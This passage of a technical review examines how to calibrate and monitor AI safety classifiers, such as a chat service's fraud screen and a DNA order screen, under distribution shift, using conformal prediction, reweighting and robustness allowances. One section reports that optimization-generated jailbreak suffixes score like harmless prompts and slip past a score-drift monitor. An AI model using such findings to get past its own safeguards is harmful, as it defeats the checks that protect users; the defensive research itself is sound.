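|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 97.14% | 2.86% | 143 | 143 | 0 |
| One stage | 99.24% | 0.70% | 38 | 35 | 3 |
| Existing datasets only | 96.10% | 3.88% | 195 | 194 | 1 |
| Synthetic text only | 97.54% | 2.46% | 123 | 123 | 0 |

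So the sample contained some information about misses, but very little. With no misses in eight, the true miss rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. With three misses in eight, it could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

Cheng and colleagues call the one-stage detector their best on production data because it had by far the fewest false alarms. It also appears to have missed the most health advice. On a separate benchmark with 241 examples of health advice, it missed 27.8%, while the two-stage detector missed 14.9%. A service that chose its detector by accuracy on this production sample would probably let more harm through.

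### Watching scores after release

A service that passes these checks before release is still vulnerable to later changes in its traffic. The service won't know the true label of most messages, so it might monitor the classifier's scores instead. Leong tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set and raises an alarm when the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold.

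Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. The 800 runs covered four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. A run counted as a success only if the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised no alarm in a paired run without the change. The monitor succeeded in 694 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. It eventually raised an alarm in every run, so all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or in the paired run.

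However, the monitor detected a change in the mix of inputs, not in the miss rate. The reference prompts were harmless and the new ones were mostly harmful, so the alarm would go off whether the classifier gave every harmful prompt a high score or had begun to miss them.

The chat service would find it even harder to detect a change in its miss rate this way, because only one message in a thousand is a fraud request. If the scores of all fraud requests suddenly dropped, the share of traffic below any given score would change by at most 0.1 percentage points. Only about 10% of 100-message windows would contain any fraud requests. In Leong's simulations, about 20% of inputs had to change before the monitor detected the change 80% of the time. Methods that add up small deviations over a longer period reached the same detection rate when 4% of inputs changed, which is still 40 times the share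 of fraud in this traffic.

Harmful requests that score like harmless ones are even harder to notice. Leong fed the monitor 22 harmful prompts with suffixes generated by an optimization program to fool one of the classifiers. Those that kept their full suffix scored about 0.01 on that classifier, much like harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The test used few prompts, but the reason for the failure is general, since a harmful prompt that the classifier confidently scores as harmless hardly changes the distribution of scores.

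Changes in harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the monitor's false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. A service should therefore set up such a monitor on its own traffic, and label some messages when the alarm goes off rather than let the alarm adjust the threshold automatically. Leong's automatic repair, which reweighted the calibration examples, failed without warning for three of the four classifiers.

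### When to recalibrate

Rahman and colleagues argue for recalibrating from a bound that applies to each role. If a threshold keeps the violation rate within alpha on the calibration source, the rate on new data is at most alpha plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. Recalibrating on labelled examples from the new data gives a new guarantee without the added distance, provided that later inputs are exchangeable with those examples. A new model, family of attacks or environment therefore suspends the old guarantee, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

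The distance would make a poor trigger because nobody knows it in practice, and it can be large long before the miss rate rises. When Rahman and colleagues gradually added noise to their detector, a fixed threshold for each role exceeded its 2% budget only once the distance reached about 0.41. At that distance, the bound for a threshold that started at 2% would allow a violation rate as high as 43%.

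Recalibration also can't fix a score that no longer separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. When attackers stopped leaving the exact account number or address in the hidden text, one frozen threshold let through 4.8% of recipients and accounts on average, and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating a separate threshold for each role cut this to 0.04%, but the safeguard then blocked or changed 84% of harmless values.

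Some methods keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. In Kotte's test with ordered data, one of these failed to meet its target in one configuration instead of 15. But it uses feedback on errors in the system's answers, and the chat service has no equivalent because its reviewers see the messages it flags, while the misses are among those it lets through. Kotte proves that even feedback on every error in the answers isn't enough to guarantee the target under arbitrary change, unless the system also gets feedback on what would have happened on the inputs it declined.

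The service therefore has to use labelled messages, both flagged and unflagged, to decide when to recalibrate the fraud screen. Suppose it audits enough random traffic each quarter to find 60 real positives, and recalibrates if the current threshold misses seven or more of them. If the true miss rate is still 5%, the service will recalibrate unnecessarily in about 3% of quarters. If the rate has risen to 12.6%, the service will detect the change within one quarter 64% of the time, and within two quarters 87% of the time. Each audit requires reviewing about 60,000 messages. The service should start one early when it retrains the classifier, changes its policy or gets an unexplained alarm from the score monitor.

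## Reweighting examples toward the harmful inputs seen in deployment

If an audit shows that a calibration set has the right kinds of fraud in the wrong proportions, the service can keep its examples but give some more weight than others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that the conformal guarantee still holds if each example is weighted in proportion to its density ratio, which here compares kinds of request instead of scores.

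### A calibration set with the wrong mix

Suppose the chat service has 1,000 positives of three kinds, and users send the same kinds in different proportions. Each weight is the users' share divided by the calibration share:

| Kind of request | Share of calibration set | Share of users' fraud requests | Weight | Miss rate at current threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 60% | 20% | 1/3 | 2% |
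| Fake invoices | 30% | 30% | 1 | 5% |
| Romance-scam scripts | 10% | 50% | 5 | 23% |

The current threshold misses 12 phishing emails, 15 fake invoices and 23 romance scams, which is 50 of the 1,000 positives, or 5.0%. (The n + 1 rule would allow only 49, but this example uses 50 to keep the numbers round.) Weighted by the users' proportions, the miss rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.5 × 23%, or 13.4%. It is higher because the classifier does worst on romance scams, which are five times as common among users as in the calibration set.

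### The weighted rule

The ordinary rule picks the highest threshold at which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most alpha. The weighted rule replaces each count with a weight. For a new request with weight w, the threshold t is the highest one at which

(weight of calibration positives scoring below t + w) / (weight of all calibration positives + w) ≤ alpha.

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so the service only needs their relative sizes.

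To see why the rule works, we can imagine shuffling the 1,000 calibration positives together with the next real one, so that nobody knows which is new. If they were exchangeable, each would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the new one. With the weights above, a given romance scam is 15 times as likely to be the new one as a given phishing email. The chance that the new request is among the lowest-scoring examples therefore equals those examples' share of the total weight, which the rule keeps within alpha.

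The new request's own weight affects the threshold. The calibration positives weigh 1,000 in total, so if the new request is a romance scam, with a weight of 5, the positives below the threshold can weigh at most 0.05 × 1,005 − 5, or 45.25. For a phishing email, the limit is 49.7. Nobody knows when a message arrives what kind of fraud it is, or whether it is fraud at all, but the service can use the largest weight for every message. This gives the lowest of the three thresholds, so the guarantee still holds.

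At the current threshold the missed positives weigh 134, about three times the allowance. Suppose the low scores are distributed as follows:

| Kind of request | Missed at old threshold | Their weight | Missed at new threshold | Their weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fake invoices | 15 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Romance-scam scripts | 23 | 115 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 134 | 15 | 45 |

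The threshold falls from the 51st smallest score to the 16th. It can't be any higher, because missing one more phishing email would bring the weight to 45.33. Suppose the scores for each kind of fraud and for the harmless messages were normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The threshold would then have to fall by about 0.65, and a service that had been flagging 8.8% of harmless messages would flag about 24%.

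The new threshold still misses 8% of romance scams. The guarantee allows this because it covers only the average over users' fraud requests. Calibrating each kind of fraud separately and using the lowest threshold would work without knowing how common each kind is among users' requests, but it would allow only four missed romance scams in the calibration set and so cause more false alarms.

### What the rule assumes

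The rule needs correct density ratios, and every kind of real positive must appear in the calibration set. If users also send fake parcel notices and the calibration set has none, calculating their ratio would require dividing by zero. Giving the other examples more weight can't show how the classifier scores these notices. Even a kind that is present can be too rare to help. In this example, a weight above about 53 would push the allowance below zero, so the service would have to flag the request whatever its score.

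For the weighted estimate to be accurate, requests of the same kind must also have the same distribution of scores in the test examples and in deployment. Suppose the classifier misses 23% of the testers' romance scams but 40% of the users', because users paste in long chat histories. The true overall miss rate at the old threshold is then 21.9%, but the weighted estimate is still 13.4%.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Their model predicted a range for each noise level, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When they resampled the test data to favour certain conditions, the ranges from ordinary calibration contained the true value 82.2% of the time, on average over 5,000 trials. Calibration with the true weights raised this to 90.8%, and calibration with weights estimated from the data raised it to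 91.0%.

The test was easier than screening for fraud. Each measurement had only five input variables, and the shift followed a simple formula that one of the two estimation methods could represent exactly. The researchers also created the shift by resampling the data, which guaranteed that a given wing section under given conditions behaved the same way before and after the shift.

### How much information is left

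Uneven weights make the threshold less reliable, because a few examples have a large influence on it. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the fraud example, this is 1,000² / 2,867, or about 349. Tibshirani and colleagues found that coverage from the weighted method varied about as much as coverage from the ordinary method on unshifted data with a sample of the effective size.

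However, this measure can be too optimistic when the target miss rate is low. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the precision of the threshold depends mostly on the weights of the examples it misses. In the fraud example with normally distributed scores, about 90% of the real positives that a correct threshold misses are romance scams, which have the largest weight.

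Pournaderi's large-sample formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for the true miss rate, whereas an effective sample size of 349 would give 1.2. The 1,000 weighted positives therefore set this threshold about as precisely as 220 exchangeable ones would. The 349 figure would be right if the weights were unrelated to the scores, but the service is reweighting because the kinds of harmful input its testers neglected get lower scores.

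### Comparing harmful with harmful

The usual way to estimate density ratios is to train a model to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the model assigns probability p to an input being from deployment, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues used this method, which needs no labels from deployment.

It runs into trouble with a fraud screen because the ratio has to compare harmful requests with harmful requests, and only one message in a thousand is harmful. Suppose the service receives a million messages, including 1,000 fraud requests in the proportions above, and the model can't tell fraud from harmless messages on the same subject:

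| Kind of request | Fraud requests in traffic | Harmless messages that read like them | True weight | Weight estimated from all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 200 | 10,000 | 1/3 | 0.38 |
| Fake invoices | 300 | 30,000 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Romance-scam scripts | 500 | 4,000 | 5 | 1.0 |

Fake invoices get the largest weight because so many people ask for help with real ones. With these weights, the estimated miss rate at the old threshold is 6.1% instead of 13.4%, and the service would lower the threshold only slightly.

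The model can do almost perfectly in training just by learning that the calibration set is harmful and the traffic isn't. Also learning how users' fraud differs from the testers' would barely improve its training performance. In principle, a model that separated harmful from harmless perfectly could still get the ratios right, because the odds of coming from deployment could be very low for every calibration positive and still be correct relative to each other.

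The most direct solution is to compare the calibration set with real positives from a random audit. If 30 of 60 audited positives are romance scams, the 95% confidence interval for their share is roughly 37% to 63%. If the ratio of phishing emails to fake invoices stays fixed, the estimated miss rate at the old threshold is between about 11% and 16% across that interval. This range doesn't include uncertainty in the miss rate for each kind.

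The review queue could also provide a weaker estimate. In the example, the classifier flags 196 of the 200 phishing emails, 285 of the 300 fake invoices and 385 of the 500 romance scams, so romance scams make up 44% of the confirmed fraud instead of 50%. Dividing each count by the classifier's catch rate on the testers' examples of that kind recovers the true numbers, but only if the classifier catches users' requests at the same rate. Reviewers can't check this from the queue, which also contains no examples of any kind of fraud that the classifier always misses.

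Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, studied how to train a classifier when the labelled positives (here, harmful examples) differ from those in deployment. They used unlabelled data from both training and deployment, and assumed that harmless inputs have the same distribution in both and that the share of harmful inputs in each is known. One of their methods estimates the distribution of harmless inputs from the training data and, in effect, subtracts it from the deployment data. The remainder describes the harmful inputs in deployment, even if they have nothing in common with the labelled ones. If harmless and harmful inputs can both change arbitrarily, the problem can't be solved without more data or assumptions.

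Subtraction gives unreliable estimates when fraud is this rare. The service would estimate the number of romance scams by subtracting 4,000 harmless messages from a total of 4,500 similar messages. If harmless requests of that type rose by 5%, perhaps around Valentine's Day, the estimate would rise from 500 to 700. The same percentage rise in requests for real invoices would raise the estimate of fake invoices from 300 to 1,800.

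### When every weight falls to its floor

Leong combined the monitor described earlier with an automatic repair. After an alarm, a model compared the embeddings of 300 calibration prompts with those of the new prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, here taken from inside the safety classifier. The model's odds, limited to between 0.1 and 10, were used as weights, and the weighted rule had a coverage target of 90%.

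For three of the four classifiers (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma), every weight fell to 0.1. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, which let the model separate the calibration prompts from the new ones perfectly, so it scored no calibration prompt as similar to a new one. The equal weights corrected nothing, but they gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, the best possible value, so a team that checked only this number would think the reweighting had worked.

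Even so, coverage sometimes rose a little. Leong gave the new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of its own density ratio. With 300 calibration weights of 0.1, this raises the rule's target to 93.0% of the calibration scores, compared with 90.3% if every weight were 1. A small rise in coverage can therefore come from the formula alone.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to the 32 dimensions along which they varied most. On the study's "temporal" shift, coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. The effective sample sizes fell to about 20 and 85, respectively, which shows that the weights were now having an effect, though Llama Guard's threshold was based on very little information. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128.

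These results don't show that reweighting can correct a miss rate. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so the model was comparing harmless prompts with harmful ones, and none of the figures is a miss rate calibrated on harmful examples. Coverage was the share of prompts whose true label was among those the method allowed, so a method that allowed both labels for every prompt would have perfect coverage. Leong didn't measure how often the method allowed both. The "temporal" shift was a public collection of jailbreaks inserted at a known point, not a change over time. Leong didn't test the 32-dimension version on the other shifts.

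The collapse is still good evidence that this method of estimating weights can fail unnoticed. A service should check how many weights are at the floor or ceiling, and whether the reweighted calibration set matches the service's audited positives on features such as language, length and kind of fraud.

### Coarse and fine weights

The fraud example uses coarse weights, giving every request of the same kind the same weight, while Leong gives each prompt its own. Coarse weights need only a few proportions, which a small audit can estimate, but they are valid only if requests of the same kind score alike in the test set and in deployment. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if only the distribution of a simple variable has changed, and everything else is distributed as before given that variable, the ratio for that variable is enough. They suggest this for high-dimensional data such as genetic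 measurements, where a ratio based on all the measurements would be hard to estimate.

Fine weights can in principle correct for differences within a kind. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, used them for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They consider it infeasible to estimate density ratios from raw text, so they train a model to estimate them from embeddings. Even then, a new question can get a far larger weight than any calibration question, and the rule must then allow every possible answer.

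To avoid this, Lin and colleagues replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. On MMLU, a benchmark covering many subjects, they report more reliable coverage than without weights. But the replacement matters most for questions unlike any in the calibration set, where the original rule would be most cautious. Their problem was also easier than the fraud screen's in one respect, because every new question belonged to the target population, so they didn't have to find the harmful ones first.

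A fine-grained weight can be very wrong even when the model's probabilities are nearly right. If the correct probability that an example comes from deployment is 98%, the odds are 49. An estimate of 99% gives odds of 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that the error in the weight can grow without limit where the calibration set has few examples and deployment has many. It uses kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights directly so that the average features of the weighted calibration set match those of the deployment data. This avoids dividing by a tiny probability, but the service would still have to match its examples to harmful deployment inputs rather than to all traffic.

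A service can start with coarse weights and split a kind when there is reason to. Suppose half of the 100 romance-scam examples are opening messages, of which the classifier misses 10%, and half are requests for money, of which it misses 36%. Among users, requests for money make up 80% of romance scams. Splitting the kind gives opening messages a weight of 2 and requests for money a weight of 8, which raises the estimated miss rate at the old threshold from 13.4% to 17.3% and lowers the effective sample size from 349 to 265.

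The split helps because the two parts have different miss rates and users send them in different proportions from the testers. If the miss rates or the proportions were the same, the estimate would stay at 13.4%. With about 60 audited positives, a service can probably estimate weights for three or four kinds of fraud, but not weights based on hundreds of numbers per request.

### Guarantees with known and estimated ratios

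Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the weighted rule to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, so a service could also use it to limit the share of fraudulent requests missed per conversation. They proved this for known ratios and left estimated ratios to future research. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers losses that can rise or fall, such as a loss that combines misses and false alarms. It warns that large ratios may require a larger calibration set, and that a guarantee with estimated weights would have to account for the error in the weights and the effect of choosing the threshold from the same data.

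Pournaderi shows that if the service estimates the weights without using the calibration examples, the miss rate can be off target by at most half the average absolute difference between the true and estimated weights, plus sampling error. Suppose the service estimates that romance scams make up 40% of users' fraud requests and phishing 30%, when the true shares are 50% and 20%. The limit is then 10 percentage points. With normal scores, a threshold chosen to miss 5% under the wrong shares misses 6.0%, which is only 1 point off. The limit is much larger because it has to hold even for the worst possible scores, while errors in the weights affect the miss rate only if they are related to the score. Confusing two kinds of fraud that the classifier scores alike would not change the miss rate.

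Pournaderi's limit holds with a chosen confidence for the threshold a service installs, but it includes an allowance for sampling error, so the true miss rate can exceed the target. If the service knows the ratios, it can avoid this by lowering the nominal target, and he shows by how much. In the three-kind example, his formula gives a nominal target of about 1.1% if the service wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5%. The missed calibration positives can then have a total weight of at most 10.9 out of 1,000, so the threshold can miss no more than two of the romance scams.

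An earlier method by Park and colleagues, which Pournaderi uses for comparison, discards examples at random until the proportions match those in deployment. The service would keep all 100 romance scams, about 60 of the 300 fake invoices and about 40 of the 600 phishing emails. It could then treat the remaining 200 or so as an ordinary calibration set, for which the binomial calculation allows four misses, or 2%. In this example that is less strict than Pournaderi's 1.1%, but two teams with the same 1,000 examples would get different thresholds depending on which ones they kept.

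Pournaderi's method works better when the largest weights apply to a small part of deployment. In his main example, a group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of deployment, so its weight is about 21. Discarding examples would leave only about 5% of the calibration set. His limit depends mainly on the average weight in the 5% of deployment with the largest weights, and that average is only 5.2 in this example.

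A service can also cap its largest weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) shows that, if the true weights average 1, a cap can change the weighted share of scores below any threshold by at most the average weight it removes. Capping the small group's weight at 1 in Pournaderi's example would therefore change that share by at most about one percentage point. Capping the weight of romance scams at 3 instead of 5 could change it by up to 20 points, because they make up half of users' fraud requests.

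A service that adds audited positives and resets its threshold every quarter needs a guarantee that holds as the calibration set grows. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, show that the usual high-confidence corrections apply to only one set size, and that the true error rate will repeatedly exceed its target as the set keeps growing. Their larger correction holds at every size at once with a chosen probability, and it works for miss rates and for examples weighted by known density ratios. It assumes that the deployment distribution stays fixed, so if romance scams went from 50% to 70% of users' requests, the service would need new weights and a new guarantee. The weights are known exactly only when they come from a sampling design. Otherwise, the service has to estimate them or allow for a range of possible values.

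## Adding an allowance for mismatch that cannot be corrected

Weights can correct how much each kind of fraud in a service's examples counts, but they can't correct a mismatch the service is unable to measure, such as a kind of request that no tester tried. If the service assumes that this mismatch is no larger than a stated amount, it can calibrate to a stricter target and still limit the true miss rate. If the mismatch is larger than assumed, the true miss rate may exceed that limit.

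### Adding the distance to the target

As before, F(t) is the share of real positives scoring below the threshold t, and G(t) is the same share for the calibration source. Let d be the largest amount by which F exceeds G at any threshold. Then, whatever threshold the rule picks,

F(t) ≤ G(t) + d.

Averaged over calibration sets, G(t) is at most alpha, so the true miss rate is at most alpha + d on average. This proof requires the calibration examples and the next real positive to be independent draws.

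The gap d can't exceed the total variation distance between the two score distributions. That distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, and "the score is below t" is one such event. The distance between the score distributions is no larger than the distance between the text distributions, because scoring a text can't add information.

Suppose the fraud service assumes that d is at most 2 percentage points. To keep the true miss rate within 5%, it calibrates at 3%. With 199 positives, this moves t from the 10th smallest score to the 6th. The inequality holds at every threshold, so the same allowance also works with the high-confidence version of the rule. For 95% confidence that the installed threshold misses at most 5% of real positives, t has to be the 2nd smallest score.

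Reducing this allowance requires further assumptions. If 2% of users' requests are of a kind that always gets the lowest possible score, and they replace requests that always got the highest, the true miss rate is exactly 2 percentage points above G(t).

An additive allowance is useless once it is as large as the target. With a distance of 0.2 and a 1% target, the ceiling is 21%. Lowering the ceiling to 1% would require a nominal target of −19%, so the service would have to flag everything. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) raises the related objection that total variation bounds can't show how the gap changes with alpha. In the earlier example of two normal score distributions, the distance adds 19.7 points at every target.

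### The general theorem

Rina Foygel Barber and her co-authors prove a more general additive bound in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. For each calibration example, they use the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole sequence before and after swapping that example with the new one. The loss of coverage is at most the sum of these n distances divided by n + 1.

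For independent examples at a distance d from the new one, each swap distance is at most 2d − d², because the swap changes two places in the sequence. With d = 0.2, this allows for a loss of up to 36 percentage points, compared with 20 from the short proof. But the theorem holds however the examples depend on one another, so it also covers calibration requests that all copy one circulating guide. If no two scores are equal, the miss rate can fall below alpha by at most the same allowance plus 1/(n + 1), so a small distance also limits excess caution.

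The theorem also covers weighted examples, provided the team fixes the weights in advance. The allowance is then a weighted average, so a team can reduce it by giving less weight to the examples it trusts least. Barber and her co-authors tried this on data about electricity transfers between two Australian states, which drifted over two and a half years. Ordinary ranges with a 90% target contained the true value 85.2% of the time. When each measurement counted 1% less than the one after it, coverage rose to 89.0%. They needed only a belief that recent data were more relevant to choose the weights, but they could not have calculated a guaranteed figure without knowing the distances, which were unknown.

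### Dividing the target by a ratio

A service may find it easier to limit how badly its calibration set under-represents any kind of request. Suppose no kind of real positive is more than R times as common among users as in the calibration set, and requests of the same kind score alike in both. Each kind then contributes at most R times as much to the true miss rate as to G(t). Adding up the kinds gives

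F(t) ≤ R × G(t),

so the true miss rate is at most R times alpha on average. To meet its target, the service calibrates at alpha/R.

With R = 5 and a 5% target, the threshold t is calibrated to a 1% miss rate. This requires at least 99 positives, and with exactly 99, t is the lowest of their scores. A 1% target would require at least 499 positives, and a 0.1% target at least 4,999.

In the earlier set of 1,000 positives, romance scams were five times as common among users as in the calibration set, and no other kind had a larger ratio. Dividing the 5% limit by five means calibrating at 1%, which allows nine misses, compared with 15 under the weighted rule. The stricter rule causes more false alarms, but the service can apply it without knowing which kind its testers neglected. An additive allowance could not have given a 5% limit, because the total variation distance between the user and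 calibration mixes is 40 points.

An appendix to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* gives a multiplicative bound under a different assumption, that a share e of the calibration source is arbitrary and the rest is distributed like real positives. The error rate for independent examples is then at most alpha/(1 − e), so a 5% limit becomes 6.25% if 20% of the source is arbitrary. This is the ratio rule with R = 1/(1 − e). Assuming R = 5 therefore means assuming that at least a fifth of the calibration source looks like real harmful traffic, whatever the other four-fifths look like.

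The multiplicative form doesn't work when no finite R is large enough. This happens when the calibration set lacks a kind of request that users send, and it also happens with the two normal score distributions from earlier. If a service assumed R = 5 for those distributions and wanted a true miss rate of 0.1%, it would calibrate at 0.02%, but the threshold that misses 0.02% of the calibration source misses 0.12% of real positives.

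The additive form helps when the calibration set lacks a kind of request that is rare among users, and a service can combine it with the multiplicative form. Suppose at most 2% of users' fraud requests belong to kinds the service's testers never tried, and no other kind is more than three times as common among users as in the calibration set. The true miss rate is then at most 2% plus three times G(t), so calibrating at 1% keeps it within 5%.

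### Limits on other measures of divergence

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) protect against every distribution whose f-divergence from the calibration source is within an assumed limit. An f-divergence averages some function of the density ratio over the source. They prove that the worst-case threshold is always an ordinary threshold at a stricter nominal target, which depends on the function, the limit and alpha, but not on the scores.

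One member of the family, the chi-square divergence, is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1. If it is at most v, then

F(t) ≤ G(t) + √(v × G(t) × (1 − G(t))).

This allowance shrinks as the target gets stricter, though more slowly than the target does. It can also be finite when R isn't. For the two normal distributions v is 0.284, which gives these ceilings:

| Nominal target | True miss rate | Ceiling from total variation | Ceiling from chi-square |
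|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 29.7% | 26.0% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 16.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 19.8% | 1.8% |

The chi-square ceiling is clearly better here, particularly at strict targets. But the chi-square divergence is infinite if the calibration source lacks a kind of harmful example, so the ceiling doesn't help with the case that worries a safety team most.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) does allow for kinds of example missing from the calibration set. Its method lets every score move by a small amount and then lets a limited share of examples move anywhere. For the fraud screen, users' typing errors might change any score by up to 0.1, and up to 2% of requests might be unlike anything in the calibration set. The service would calibrate at 3% and then lower the threshold by 0.1.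 If scores can't move by small amounts, the method reduces to the additive rule, with the distance counted once.

All these methods guard against the worst shift of a given size, including shifts the service could have corrected. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticizes Cauchois and colleagues for not distinguishing a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes relate to them, and it treats the two separately, which makes its method more efficient. A fraud service could similarly reweight the mix of fraud kinds and use the allowance only for differences within a kind. Suppose romance scams make up half of users' fraud requests, and the classifier misses users' romance scams at most 4 points more often than testers'. If the miss rates for the other kinds match, the allowance is 2 points, and the service can run the weighted rule at 3%.

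### Who supplies the bound

The theorems assume a maximum size for the mismatch. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), on monitoring autonomous systems as they run, assumes such a limit and uses the additive rule as its simplest case. So does *When Environments Shift* (2026), on safe planning. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares several ways to measure the mismatch, and each guarantee also assumes a maximum.

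Cauchois and colleagues choose the allowance by searching the calibration data for large subgroups with unusually bad scores, then making it big enough for the threshold to hold on those subgroups too. They reason that future data may differ from past data about as much as parts of the past data differ from each other, but they call the method "still heuristic". For the fraud screen, this comes close to calibrating each kind separately and using the lowest threshold, so it has the same weakness with unfamiliar kinds.

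Aolaritei and colleagues knew the size of the shift in some of their experiments because they had created it. They added noise to images and changed between 1% and 5% of the test labels, and their adjusted method kept coverage at its 90% target while the standard method fell short. On photographs from wildlife cameras, where the shift was real, they tried a grid of allowances and recorded which ones reached 90% on the labelled test images. A service can't test allowances this way before release without labelled real positives, and Aolaritei and colleagues leave automatic estimation of the allowance to future work.

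A service would do better to use such positives in the direct test of a single threshold described earlier, which can confirm a 5% target with only 59, than to estimate d from them. A standard inequality limits how far the observed distribution of scores can lie from the true one. With 60 real positives, it leaves a margin of about 16 points at 95% confidence, even if the calibration distribution is known exactly. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 15,000.

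If the service has no such data, the bound is a judgement about what users might send. Someone should write it down with reasons, such as "at most 2% of fraud requests are of kinds our testers never tried, because the last two audits found none among 120". Those audits would support a limit of about 2.5% at 95% confidence, slightly above the stated 2%, and only for the months audited. Under the additive rule, a slightly wrong bound does limited harm. If the service allows 2 points and the true distance is 3, the average miss rate exceeds its target by at most 1 point.

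### CRC-Screen

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applies an additive allowance to a safety classifier for DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins, usually by comparing them with lists of known hazards. This comparison can miss a toxin from a family of organisms the lists don't cover.

Hasan took 200 toxins and 400 other proteins from UniProt, a curated protein database. The classifier combines three signals: how much a sequence overlaps with known toxins, the average hazard score from five language models based on the protein's description, and how closely that description resembles those of known toxins. Hasan held out one family at a time, ten times in all, removing its toxins from the training data, the calibration set and the reference lists. This left 51 to 58 toxins for calibration. With a 5% target, the rule then allows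 one miss and sets the threshold at the second-lowest score.

Hasan estimated the total variation distance between calibration and test scores for each family and added it to the 5% target to get a ceiling. The classifier missed none of the held-out toxins. The last column below gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate that follows from the test alone:

| Family held out | Estimated distance | Stated ceiling | Toxins tested, none missed | Upper limit from the test |
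|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit vipers | 0.19 | 24% | 29 | 9.8% |
| Cone snails | 0.30 | 35% | 22 | 12.7% |
| Buthid scorpions | 0.23 | 28% | 21 | 13.3% |
| Tarantulas | 0.36 | 41% | 13 | 20.6% |
| Sea snakes and relatives | 0.20 | 25% | 11 | 23.8% |
| Sea anemones | 0.43 | 48% | 10 | 25.9% |
| Cobras and relatives | 0.23 | 28% | 10 | 25.9% |
| True vipers | 0.41 | 46% | 9 | 28.3% |
| Recluse spiders | 0.37 | 42% | 8 | 31.2% |
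| Wolf spiders | 0.44 | 49% | 5 | 45% |

Zero misses on five wolf-spider toxins is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%. Even so, the test gives an upper limit below the stated ceiling for every family, without any estimate of distance. These limits apply to further toxins from the same family, drawn from the database in the same way.

The classifier also raised few false alarms, flagging one of 20 harmless proteins in the sea-anemone test and none in the other nine tests. Sequence overlap alone, calibrated to the same target, flagged every harmless protein. This is encouraging evidence for combining the signals. But four of the ten families are snakes and three are spiders, so most of the held-out families had relatives in the calibration set. A toxin from an unrelated organism might be harder to catch.

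Hasan calls the ceilings certified but acknowledges that the distance estimate is "not an upper bound". The theorem limits the miss rate to alpha + d only if the true distance is at most d. Since the estimate used for d may be too small, the true miss rate can exceed the ceiling without contradicting the theorem.

The estimated distance could be too small for two reasons. Hasan sorted the scores into 50 equal bins and compared the share in each, which hides any difference within a bin. In the pit-viper test, the threshold was 0.598. If every calibration toxin had scored 0.599 and every new one 0.597, they would have shared a bin and the estimated distance would have been zero, but the classifier would have missed every new toxin. Hasan also describes comparing calibration scores with test scores, without limiting the comparison to toxins. If it included the harmless proteins, which outnumber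 the toxins two to one, and their scores hardly changed, the distance between the toxins' scores could be up to three times the estimate.

Sampling error probably has the opposite effect, making the measured distances too large, because a few scores spread over 50 bins rarely match closely even when they come from the same distribution. So the ceilings may all be true. To certify them, Hasan would need an upper limit on each distance at a stated confidence level, and would have to include the chance that those limits are wrong in the final claim.

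Even a correct upper limit would apply only to the family used to calculate it. Hasan calculated each distance using the held-out family's scores, which a DNA company wouldn't have for a family it had never seen. The upper limits also don't account for customers who word an order's description to evade the screen.

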